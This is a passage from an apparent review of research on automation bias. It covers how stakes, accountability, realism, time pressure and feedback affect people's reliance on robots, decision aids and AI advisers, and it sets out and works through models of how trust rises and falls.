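In one experiment, higher stakes appear to have increased over-reliance. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to examine pictures of block-like virtual creatures for signs of an invented bone disease, first alone and then with an AI's diagnosis. The AI was right about 28 of the 40 creatures and wrong about 12. Some participants read that the disease was mild, and that they would get a bonus of £1.50 which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The others read that it was life-threatening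 and had a £4.50 bonus at risk if they fell below 90%. (Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.)

Johnson predicted that higher stakes would make people slower, more accurate, less trusting of the AI and less likely to follow its mistakes. Of the 52 people in the analysis, those with higher stakes did take longer when they had the AI's help. But they were no more accurate overall, and they gave more wrong diagnoses when the AI was wrong, a modest difference with an effect size of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trusted the AI as much as the other group did, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that higher stakes make people reluctant to trust a machine.

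Longer thinking also seems to have helped only when the stakes were low. In the low-stakes group, each additional standard deviation of decision time roughly tripled the odds that a participant would stick to a right answer when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes group, it left the odds almost unchanged. These odds ratios suggest that deliberation did not help the high-stakes group, although Johnson describes these participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. Johnson proposes that the pictures were hard to judge, so people under pressure could not confirm their own view and passed the responsibility to the AI. In terms of Holstein and colleagues' model, they may have lowered their estimate of their own accuracy.

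The study is small, and the stakes may not have differed as intended, since both groups gave the importance of the diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5. The higher-stakes group also had a harder target, and people who expect to fall short of 90% may turn to the AI for that reason alone. Still, given this result, it is unsafe to assume that people who try harder will rely less on the machine. Extra effort helps when people can find evidence against the machine, such as a gauge that contradicts the alarm, but when the evidence is ambiguous it may only make them more aware that they are unsure.

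### Having to justify oneself

Most operators in a crisis get no bonus for a right decision, but they may have to explain a wrong one to a superior, an inquiry or a court. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some of 181 non-pilots answerable for their performance. Participants answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the automated aid than those who were not. Marcoccia and colleagues see a parallel with their own payments for accuracy, which also reduced over-reliance.

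*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment in which 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in simulated combat. Their automated aid was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. Accountable students may have caught more of the worse aid's mistakes, or they may have made less use of the better aid, so the missing difference alone does not prove that accountability helped.

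The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied accountability among airline pilots and found no significant effect on performance. Looking at the results afterwards, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

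Pilots were not assigned to feel accountable, so the link between feeling accountable and performing better may not be causal. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible, in which case making a careless pilot feel responsible might not lead to more checking. Pilots who had just performed well may also have found it easier to describe themselves as accountable.

A plausible explanation for the failure of imposed accountability is that airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's request adds little. The same request is a large change for students, who normally answer to nobody in a laboratory. If so, the student experiments show the effect of introducing accountability where there was none. People who operate systems in emergencies are already accountable, and the errors they still make are ones that accountability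 has not prevented.

Accountability can also have opposite effects on people in different professions. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers' predictions that involved no automation, compared people in research and account services with people in creative departments. Accountable research and account staff gave research data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. One interpretation is that people who expect to explain themselves rely on what their profession regards as good judgement.

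Operators who expect to be held accountable may find it safer to follow the machine. If they ignore an alert that turns out to be true, they have to explain why they thought they knew better, whereas if they obey a false one, they can answer that they followed the system. That is a complete defence where the procedures require them to follow it. Operators therefore have a reason to check alerts when they are judged on being right, but a reason not to when they are judged on following procedure. Fear of an inquiry could strengthen the reason not to check as the stakes rise.

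## Realistic settings, time pressure and apparent danger

Small bonuses and demands for justification put people under much less pressure than a fire would. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, came closer to a real emergency by using artificial smoke and fire alarms. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it and in some sessions made it enter the wrong room and circle twice on the way. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know what the experiment was about. They closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was lit with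 red lights and pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform poorly minutes earlier. Thirteen is a small sample, but it is unlikely that all 13 would have followed the robot if fewer than about three quarters of similar people would do so after seeing it fail.

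Another 16 volunteers took part in exploratory versions. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another version, during the emergency, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the other 16 must have too.

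### The same question on a screen

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments in which people had to find their way out of a maze that looked like an office. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first round, the robot went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit. The researchers had expected a failure to put people off using the robot, as it had in their earlier computer simulations.

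In one experiment, participants could earn up to a dollar per round for getting out quickly. In the other, participants saw a 60-second countdown and an emergency message, and were told they would "survive" only if they found the exit in time.

| Share of participants who chose the robot | Bonus experiment | Emergency experiment |
|---|---|---|
| In the first round | 85% | 70% |
| Again, after it had guided them well | 83% (25 of 30) | 97% (29 of 30) |
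| Again, after it had failed | 70% (42 of 60) | 52% (31 of 60) |

In the bonus experiment, the robot's failure made only a small difference to whether people used it again, and that difference could be due to chance. Of the 42 who went back to a failed robot, 20 did not say that they trusted it. In the emergency experiment, a failure put off about half of the users. Fewer people had chosen the robot to begin with, and many explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. Imagined danger seems to have made people more cautious, although the experiments also differed in their participants and in how the robots looked.

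Volunteers in the smoke-filled building did not show this caution. Realism may explain this, but the two experiments also gave people different choices. Maze users decided before each round whether to use a robot, with no time pressure and after reading that about half of people survived without one. The volunteers in the building opened a door and found a robot already giving directions. The robots' earlier failures also differed. When a robot got lost in the emergency maze, its user died in the simulation, and the next round repeated the same task. The robot in the building had only taken an indirect route to a meeting.

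The maze results, too, reflect more than reliance. At least 13 of the 31 people who went back to a failed robot in the emergency experiment said they were curious about what it would do, and few people would follow a robot through a burning building out of curiosity.

Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that physical experiments to check the simulations have had mixed results. People interpreted the robot's gestures much the same way on a screen, on video and in person, so a simulation was good enough to test whether they understood them. It was harder to predict whether people would obey the gestures. In a later online experiment by Nayyar and Wagner, only 19% of participants followed directions from a robot that had made a mistake and then handed them on to another robot. When the robot instead accompanied them to the exit,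 60% followed despite the mistake.

### Belief, obedience or no sense of danger

Wagner, who worked on the staged fire, thought that people assume robots know more than the robots really do. According to Georgia Tech, the team also suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. But the researchers had authority too. They had supplied the robot and asked the volunteers to follow it to the conference room, so following it again may have seemed like part of the experiment.

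The volunteers may not have felt in danger, and anyone who thought the smoke was fake would have seen no risk in following the robot. Wagner acknowledges that participants know they are in an experiment, and that it is hard to design a fake emergency that is convincing, harmless and acceptable to an ethics board.

Participants may have had good reason to follow the robot, even if they were frightened. The route they knew led through a hallway full of smoke, and the robot was pointing to another exit. A building's emergency robot could plausibly have information about which way was safe. In Skitka's flight task, by contrast, the gauges proved that the aid was wrong. The main experiment therefore shows strong reliance on the robot, but it is doubtful whether the 26 participants made a commission error.

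The exploratory versions come closer to showing why people followed the robot. People who believed in its competence should have hesitated after hearing that it was broken, unless they assumed that someone had repaired it. Those who were obeying the experimenter should have felt free to ignore a robot that the experimenter had just called broken. The results fit more easily with the idea that nobody felt in danger, which could also explain why some people headed for a dark room blocked by furniture. But 16 volunteers spread over several versions are too few to rule out any of these explanations. A comparison with a human guide or an illuminated sign would show whether people were deferring to a machine or to anything that gave directions.

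Behaviour in real fires also makes the result hard to apply. Georgia Tech notes that people often stay put when an alarm sounds, and sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit in favour of the entrance they know. Wagner cites the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, where some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. The volunteers, by contrast, took an unfamiliar route. The robot may have led them to overcome a strong habit, which would be useful when the robot was right, or the habit may not have affected them because they were not reacting as they would to a fire.

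Virtual reality may offer a compromise. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains that physical experiments are too difficult and costly to test many factors, while a headset could still immerse people enough to produce genuine reactions. Researchers still need to check that it does. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a virtual-reality replication of a physical evacuation study, and notes that no earlier study had compared how people respond to a robot's guidance in the two settings.

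### Wrong advice about ice

Flight simulators frighten people less than smoke does, but they are realistic in that trained pilots do a familiar job and their mistakes have visible consequences. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for handling it.

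Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the icing. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no aid. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis may do nearly the opposite of what is needed.

Some pilots would have mishandled the ice without misleading information, so the comparison with the unaided group is needed to show that the wrong information did harm.

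Realistic flying therefore did not protect these pilots from a faulty aid. But a mistake that follows wrong information counts as automation bias only if the pilot had better evidence available and enough time to use it.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information harmed performance most when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They suggested that status displays may be safer wherever an aid is not perfectly reliable, but only nine pilots used each display, so the difference between the two formats needs confirming. The effect of unfamiliarity is worrying for crises because pilots who have never met a problem have less knowledge with which to check the machine's diagnosis.

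### Nuclear control rooms

Laboratory research suggests that the more a machine does, the worse people cope when it fails. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. Their meta-analysis of 18 studies found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. More automation also made operators worse at handling failures and reduced their situation awareness, or how well they knew what the system was doing.

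Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this prediction with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear control room. The operators tested the plant's pressure relief equipment with the help of a computerised system, working at four levels from manual operation to extensive automation. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the problem no worse than the others, and their situation awareness scores were higher. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

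Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested the model, because a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system, the automation that varied, kept working. A proper test would have required the procedure system to suggest a wrong step, leave out a critical warning or stop working. A working aid for managing faults might well improve how people manage a broken valve.

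This objection is decisive for automation bias, because commission errors require wrong advice and the procedure system in this experiment gave none. The study does provide evidence about a different and common kind of crisis, in which equipment breaks while the automation keeps working. Expert crews did not seem to lose their ability to handle such failures.

Wickens and colleagues also questioned the situation awareness scores. Operators had to say which measurements were important, and someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings contradicted the scores, because they reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. That is debatable, given how inaccurately the airline pilots in the engine-fire experiment described their own behaviour.

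They also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare gains on ordinary days with losses on bad ones. Their remaining objection is that it had only eight crews in each condition, too few for a result of "no difference" to rule out a large effect. If each crew had simply passed or failed, for example, even a rise in failures from one crew in eight to five in eight would have fallen short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

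In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning had already described four studies that led them to give up on such models. They trace their position to twenty years of realistic simulator research on complex process control, and prefer to build knowledge from such settings than to start from models whose predictions they doubt. In another complex control task, Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found that more automation reduced workload during disruptions as well as in normal operation, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. These results are encouraging, but a disruption in the work is again different from an error by the machine.

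Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and say the question remains open. Neither side has yet shown what expert control-room crews do when a procedure system gives them false information.

### Working against the clock

Emergencies usually leave little time to check anything. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested how a time limit affected 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 microscope images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

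The AI improved performance overall and offset some of the decline that the time limit caused when people worked alone. But in about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one that the AI encouraged. The time limit made these errors larger but no more frequent.

To see how that is possible, it helps to measure how far advice moves a person:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

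I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Suppose that 40% of the cells are tumour cells and an expert says so, but the AI says 80%. With a weight of 0.4 the expert's final answer is 56%, and with a weight of 0.6 it is 64%. If the pathologist needs to be within ten points, both answers are wrong, so the number of errors stays the same while their size grows. (These figures are invented.)

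Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model to estimate the influence of the advice. The AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. Its influence grew under the time limit, though the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more. They describe this as anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number they have seen. But they also cite research that treats moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice as generally rational. An expert's own estimate is less reliable in a hurry, so relying more on the AI may be sensible on average, even though it leaves the expert more exposed when the AI is wrong.

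Other experiments have found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues in which time pressure increased reliance on automation, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which it reduced reliance. The effect may depend largely on how long it takes to check the machine's answer compared with answering alone. An operator who can read a gauge faster than a machine's explanation has a reason to skip the machine when facing a deadline. But a pathologist who already has an AI's number on the screen can save time only by giving the case less thought.

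The time limit in the online experiment was also milder than a deadline in a crisis. No one's life depended on meeting it, and it applied to one image at a time. An operator facing several alarms has to choose which to examine, and may never reach the false one.

### Doctors and nurses

Even without an automated aid, professionals can perform differently in a laboratory than at work. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance there had varied less from one radiologist to another.

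Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where cancers were rarer. This may not contradict the result from Gur and colleagues, who compared overall performance rather than misses alone. Radiologists may concentrate better when a patient depends on them, yet still overlook more cancers when cancers are rare. If so, realism would have improved performance in some ways and worsened it in others, and the net effect would depend on the setting.

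Both studies matter for predicting automation bias, although neither measured it. Radiologists who read better on their own have more to lose by deferring to a wrong aid, but they are also better able to notice that it is wrong. Readers also varied more in the laboratory, so the result of an experiment with only a handful of them may depend on who happened to take part.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a test with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who needed emergency attention and low concern for the rest. Participants worked with no AI, a predicted risk, notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or both the prediction and the notes.

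Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% on this kind of measure means that someone's ratings no longer distinguish emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that the ratings tend to be reversed. Adding notes to a prediction did not significantly change the results.

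The AI's misleading predictions concerned cases that nurses found easy without it, so a lack of clinical skill cannot be the main explanation. AI Frontiers attributes the errors to a change in how people thought about the patients, not to laziness or deliberate deference to the AI. If that is right, asking nurses to try harder would not help much.

These percentages describe the AI's best and worst cases, and a hospital would need to know how common each is before deciding whether to use it. The test also used real records but did not take place on a ward, so it left out the extra evidence and extra work that nurses have there. A nurse at a bedside can look at the patient's colour and breathing, or ask a colleague, and may notice that a "low risk" patient looks ill. But the nurse may also have a dozen other patients and no time to look.

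### Wargames

Political and military crises are harder to simulate, because they involve rivals, superiors and information that nobody can confirm. Armed forces and governments practise for these crises with wargames, in which teams play governments or headquarters and umpires tell them how events unfold. A wargame could place an AI adviser inside a chain of command, which an experiment on individuals cannot do. Players would see whether junior officers dare to question the AI and how commanders react when they do.

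To measure automation bias, the organisers would have to plant a mistake in the AI's advice and put the evidence against it in the players' other reports. Some teams would get the same reports without the adviser. This comparison is necessary because a team might mistake a military exercise for an invasion even without the AI's advice.

Such a design yields few observations. Forty officers in teams of five make only eight teams, four with the AI and four without, and teammates influence one another too much to count as separate observations. Planting more mistakes adds less data than it seems to, because teams that make different early decisions soon face different crises. For example, a team that has already fired on a ship cannot receive the same warning as one that has opened negotiations.

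Players also know that nobody will die. Some may escalate out of curiosity, as some people in the maze followed a failed robot to see where it went. Others may be careful because their superiors are watching. A wargame is therefore better for studying how a whole staff can fail to catch a false report than for estimating how often this would happen in a war.

### Which features of realism mattered

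Realistic experiments change many things at once, so it is often unclear which of them produced a result.

| Change in the setting | Direction of the result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined danger instead of a bonus | Fewer people used a robot after it failed | Participants and the robot's appearance |
| Smoke and a physical robot instead of a screen | More people followed a robot after it failed | The earlier failure and how people made the choice |
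| A time limit for pathologists | The AI had more influence, and errors that it caused were larger | Little, since the same experts worked with and without the limit |
| The clinic instead of the laboratory | Radiologists performed better | Probably motivation and the mix of cases |
| Expert crews in a full control room | More automation did no detectable harm | The plant failed, not the automation |

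The time limit is the cleanest of these comparisons, and it increased the AI's influence. The evidence on danger is contradictory. Danger on a screen made people warier of a machine that had failed, but smoke in a corridor did not. Neither experiment established how frightened people were. The results for pilots given wrong icing information show that expertise and realistic equipment do not guarantee protection against automation bias.

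Most of these experiments also left out other people's reactions, which an evacuation would include. In Nayyar and Wagner's online experiment, 75% of participants followed a robot that accompanied them to the exit when it had made no earlier mistake and they saw nobody else. An earlier mistake alone reduced this to 60%, and a crowd running the other way alone reduced it to 45%. Wagner reports that fewer than 12% followed the robot when both were present, compared with the roughly 30% expected if the two effects had added up. Someone who would follow a faulty machine when alone may therefore abandon it on seeing everyone else run the other way.

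## How trust rises and falls with each success and failure

In the evacuation experiments, people had only one earlier trip on which to judge the robot, while an operator in a crisis may have seen a system work thousands of times. Laboratory sessions are too short to reproduce that experience, so predictions about such operators depend on a theory of how each success and failure changes trust. The available theories make similar predictions about an hour in the laboratory but very different ones about people with years of experience.

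### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments are by John Lee and Neville Moray, who had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe the 1992 experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

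Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), who adapted it for the US Air Force, give the coefficients in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

T is trust, t is the current trial and t−1 is the trial before it. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 for a 15% deviation to 4 for a 35% deviation, and 0 when there is no fault.

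The largest fault immediately lowers the trust rating by about three points (0.740 × 4), and every 20-percentage-point loss of performance lowers it by about another 1.2 points. In the equation, trust recovers quickly after a bad trial. If the fault disappears and performance has not suffered, trust is only half a point below where it would otherwise have been on the next trial, and 0.3 points below on the one after. A long good record does little to protect trust when the machine fails, because only 57% of trust carries over from each trial to the next. After ten trials, less than half a percent of the original rating's influence is left.

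Lee and Moray gave their model such a short memory because, according to Raeth and Reising, adding evidence from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. But the participants were new to the plant, so the data cannot show whether experienced operators' memory is equally short. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) also raises the possibility that the instructions encouraged participants to make their ratings follow performance, by asking them to assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability, among other things.

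Trust alone also did not explain when people used the automation. Lee studied this problem in a doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), and in a 1994 paper with Moray. Operators compare their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in running the process by hand. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing preference for manual or automatic control accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers.

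Self-confidence may matter more in an emergency than in the pasteurisation plant. An operator who faces an unfamiliar problem may lose self-confidence as fast as trust in the machine. If so, they could leave the automation on even after seeing it fail.

### What trust has to match

Rising trust is desirable if the machine deserves it. Besides calibration, Lee and See require appropriate trust to have resolution and specificity. Resolution means that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. If a system's accuracy falls from 99% to 70% but a user's trust rating falls only from 9 to 8, resolution is poor. Specificity means that a user trusts different functions of a system to different degrees and adjusts that trust as conditions change, as an air traffic controller does by checking the automation more closely in a storm.

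Experience with a system is only one source of trust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) divides trust into three layers, following a 2015 review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including what they have heard from colleagues.

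Laboratory participants who are new to a system must rely mostly on their general disposition to trust and on what the experimenter tells them. Experienced operators have had time to learn how far to trust it, but a crisis changes their situation abruptly. Equations that update trust after each success or failure describe this learned trust, so they may not capture the change a crisis brings.

### Counting successes and failures

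A newer model keeps a running count of how the machine has performed. In Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), trust after each task follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1. Its average is:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds to a and each failure adds to b. Their starting values represent what the person expects beforehand. A failure can add more than a success, which allows for the common finding that one failure changes trust more than one success does.

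Suppose a person starts undecided, with a = b = 1, and each success adds 1 to a. After 20 successes a is 21, so trust is 21/22, or 0.955. The table shows how one failure changes trust after 20 successes and after 2,000.

| Successes before the failure | Trust before | After a failure of weight 1 | After a failure of weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.656 |
| 2,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 0.9945 |

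A failure of weight 10 costs the new user 30 percentage points of trust and the veteran half a point.

The effect of a half-point drop in trust depends on when the user thinks checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, where a check took 10 seconds and an undetected error took 20 minutes to fix, checking was worthwhile if the machine was wrong more than once in 120 occasions. Suppose that people treat 1 minus trust as the chance that the machine is wrong. The new user then estimates that chance at 1 in 22 after 20 successes, and keeps checking until the run of successes reaches 119. The veteran of 2,000 successes estimates it at 1 in 2,002 and stopped checking long ago. A failure of weight 10 raises the veteran's estimate to about 1 in 183, which is still too low to make checking worthwhile, so the veteran trusts the machine a little less but still doesn't check it.

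The weight of failures also determines whether trust ends up calibrated. If r is the machine's reliability and w is the weight of a failure relative to a success, trust settles in the long run at r / (r + (1 − r)w). With equal weights (w = 1), trust settles at r and is perfectly calibrated. With w = 10, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at only 47%, which would encourage algorithm aversion, but trust in a machine that is right 99.9% of the time still settles at 99%.

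Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while automated alerts helped them look for threats in the drones' pictures. The alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants completed 100 trials in about an hour, rating their trust after each one. The model learned from each participant's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its typical error was 7.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.1 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did.

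The model did not fit every participant. Some participants' trust fluctuated widely, and four reported hardly any trust throughout. An average over all 39 would describe neither group, and which kind of person is on duty may matter a good deal in a crisis.

How far trust falls after a failure also depends on the outcome. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test with an automated aid and told them after each of 40 trials whether their final answer was right. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the participant's final answer was also wrong. An operator who catches a false alert in time may therefore lose less trust than one who acts on it, and so learn less from the near miss about the system's unreliability.

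### If old evidence fades

In Guo and Yang's model, a success from ten years ago counts as much as one from this morning. People's memories probably don't work this way, and equal weighting would be unwise if the machine had changed in the meantime, for example through a software update. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model in which the next level of trust depends on the machine's latest performance and only a fixed number of past trust levels.

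The running count needs only a small change to include forgetting. Let S be the remembered weight of successes and F that of failures. On each occasion, both shrink by a factor λ (lambda) slightly below 1, and then a success adds 1 to S or a failure adds its weight to F. The starting values of 1 and 1 remain as a permanent background expectation:

trust = (1 + S) / (2 + S + F)

If λ is 0.995, S can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.995), or 200. However long the machine has worked, the person's trust never rises above what it would be after 200 perfectly remembered successes. This value of λ is invented, since nobody has measured it for an experienced operator. The next table compares the two versions when a failure of weight 10 follows an unbroken run of successes.

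| Successes before the failure | Fall in trust without forgetting | Fall in trust with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.8 points | 30.8 points |
| 100 | 8.8 points | 10.9 points |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 20,000 | 0.05 points | 4.7 points |

If people never forgot, they would react less and less to a failure the longer the machine had worked. Forgetting limits this effect, so someone who has seen 20,000 successes reacts exactly as someone who has seen 2,000 does.

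After 2,000 successes, the versions with and without forgetting both put the chance of an error below 1 in 120, so under the checking rule the operator would accept the first wrong output in a crisis. Once the operator discovers the mistake, the estimated chance of error in the version with forgetting jumps to about 1 in 19, and the operator checks on more than 500 further occasions before relaxing again, whereas without forgetting the operator still sees no reason to check. If a damaged sensor is producing one false reading after another, this difference could determine whether the crew catches the next one.

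Forgetting also has a drawback, because bad experiences fade. After another 1,000 successes, the remembered weight of the failure drops from 10 to less than 0.1. A single exercise in which the machine fails would then protect an operator only for a while, and the employer would have to repeat it.

A researcher could hardly tell the versions with and without forgetting apart in a one-hour session. Their predictions differ by one point after 20 successes and by about two after 100, whereas the typical error in Guo and Yang's predictions was seven. Testing more people would reduce the noise, but the version without forgetting would still produce the same fall after 20 successes as the other if its failure weight were 10.5 instead of 10. A researcher would need to observe the same people after hundreds or thousands of uses to tell whether they forget or just react slightly more strongly to failures.

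Guo and Yang attribute their model's advantage over Lee and Moray's equation partly to the way trust stabilised, so that a failure early in the session changed it more than a later one. This suggests that people remember more than the last few trials. The results cannot show whether they remember more than a hundred, because no participant had more than a hundred trials.

Raeth and Reising assumed that experienced pilots give considerable weight to older evidence, while inexperienced pilots react mainly to what has just happened. They also assumed that danger limits how far trust can recover after a failure. Victor Riley's experiments, on which they drew, only partly support the assumption about danger, because in one of them danger did not affect trust until after a second failure. Raeth and Reising's calculations for a combat mission follow from these assumptions, so they are not evidence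 about how real pilots behave.

### Advisers that are consistently wrong

These models assume that people find out whether the machine was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested what happens when people do not find out.

Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In most of the experiments the adviser was a language model, and the researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth it always contradicted the participant. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong.

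The table shows how many participants ended up agreeing with the adviser on the last question. Two of its rows come from experiments with 123 and 128 students. The others come from a third experiment, in which 203 students had conversations with the adviser.

| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
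| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, participants learned to resist an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row, though in the first experiment most of them still gave in. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.)

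The third experiment comes closest to testing commission errors. Before the last conversation, participants were on average 95% sure of the right answer, and the adviser then argued for the wrong one. Two thirds of those who had seen the adviser proved right four times abandoned their answer at its first mistake, compared with 38% of those who had met an equally accurate adviser but never learned that it was right. The confirmed successes apparently made participants more vulnerable, as a model based on counting successes would predict.

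That model needs a higher starting point, however. With a = b = 1, trust begins at one half and rises only when the machine succeeds. Jones and colleagues found that reliance was usually high from the first conversation, and that people lost trust in bad advisers more than they gained it in good ones. Guo and Yang's participants also started with a favourable view of the drones. If people trust an AI adviser from the start, experiments with new users may underestimate automation bias by less than a model of gradually growing trust implies.

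Feedback is often missing outside the laboratory. A crew that shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alarm and lands safely may not learn of the mistake until mechanics inspect the engine. Until then, they will probably remember the alarm as a success. The a in the formula therefore counts apparent successes, and trust can keep rising while a machine makes mistakes that nobody finds. Pilots and power-plant operators eventually learn about many errors, but an intelligence analyst who accepts an AI's reading of a foreign leader's motives may never find out whether it was right.

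Much of the advice's influence came from the conversation. Other students in the third experiment received only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. After four messages that participants knew had been right, 25% followed the first wrong one, compared with 67% after a conversation. This suggests that people who resist an answer given without reasons may still be persuaded by an argument, and it is more direct evidence than the earlier comparison between cadets and practitioners of causal inference.

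In a fourth experiment, with feedback, Jones and colleagues compared a newer language model with human advisers. When the model had been right on every earlier question, 90% of participants accepted its answer on the last one, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. A perfect record made little difference for human advisers (51% against 45%). Participants had to guess which kind of adviser they had only at the end, and 94% of those with the language model identified it correctly.

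These experiments compress the growth of trust into a few minutes. The conversations in the first one lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and nobody suffered from a wrong answer. The adviser's instructions also made it more persuasive than a system designed to inform. The contrast between people with and without feedback carries over best to real behaviour, because the third experiment found it again after randomly assigning participants to the two conditions.

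### Trust from other tasks

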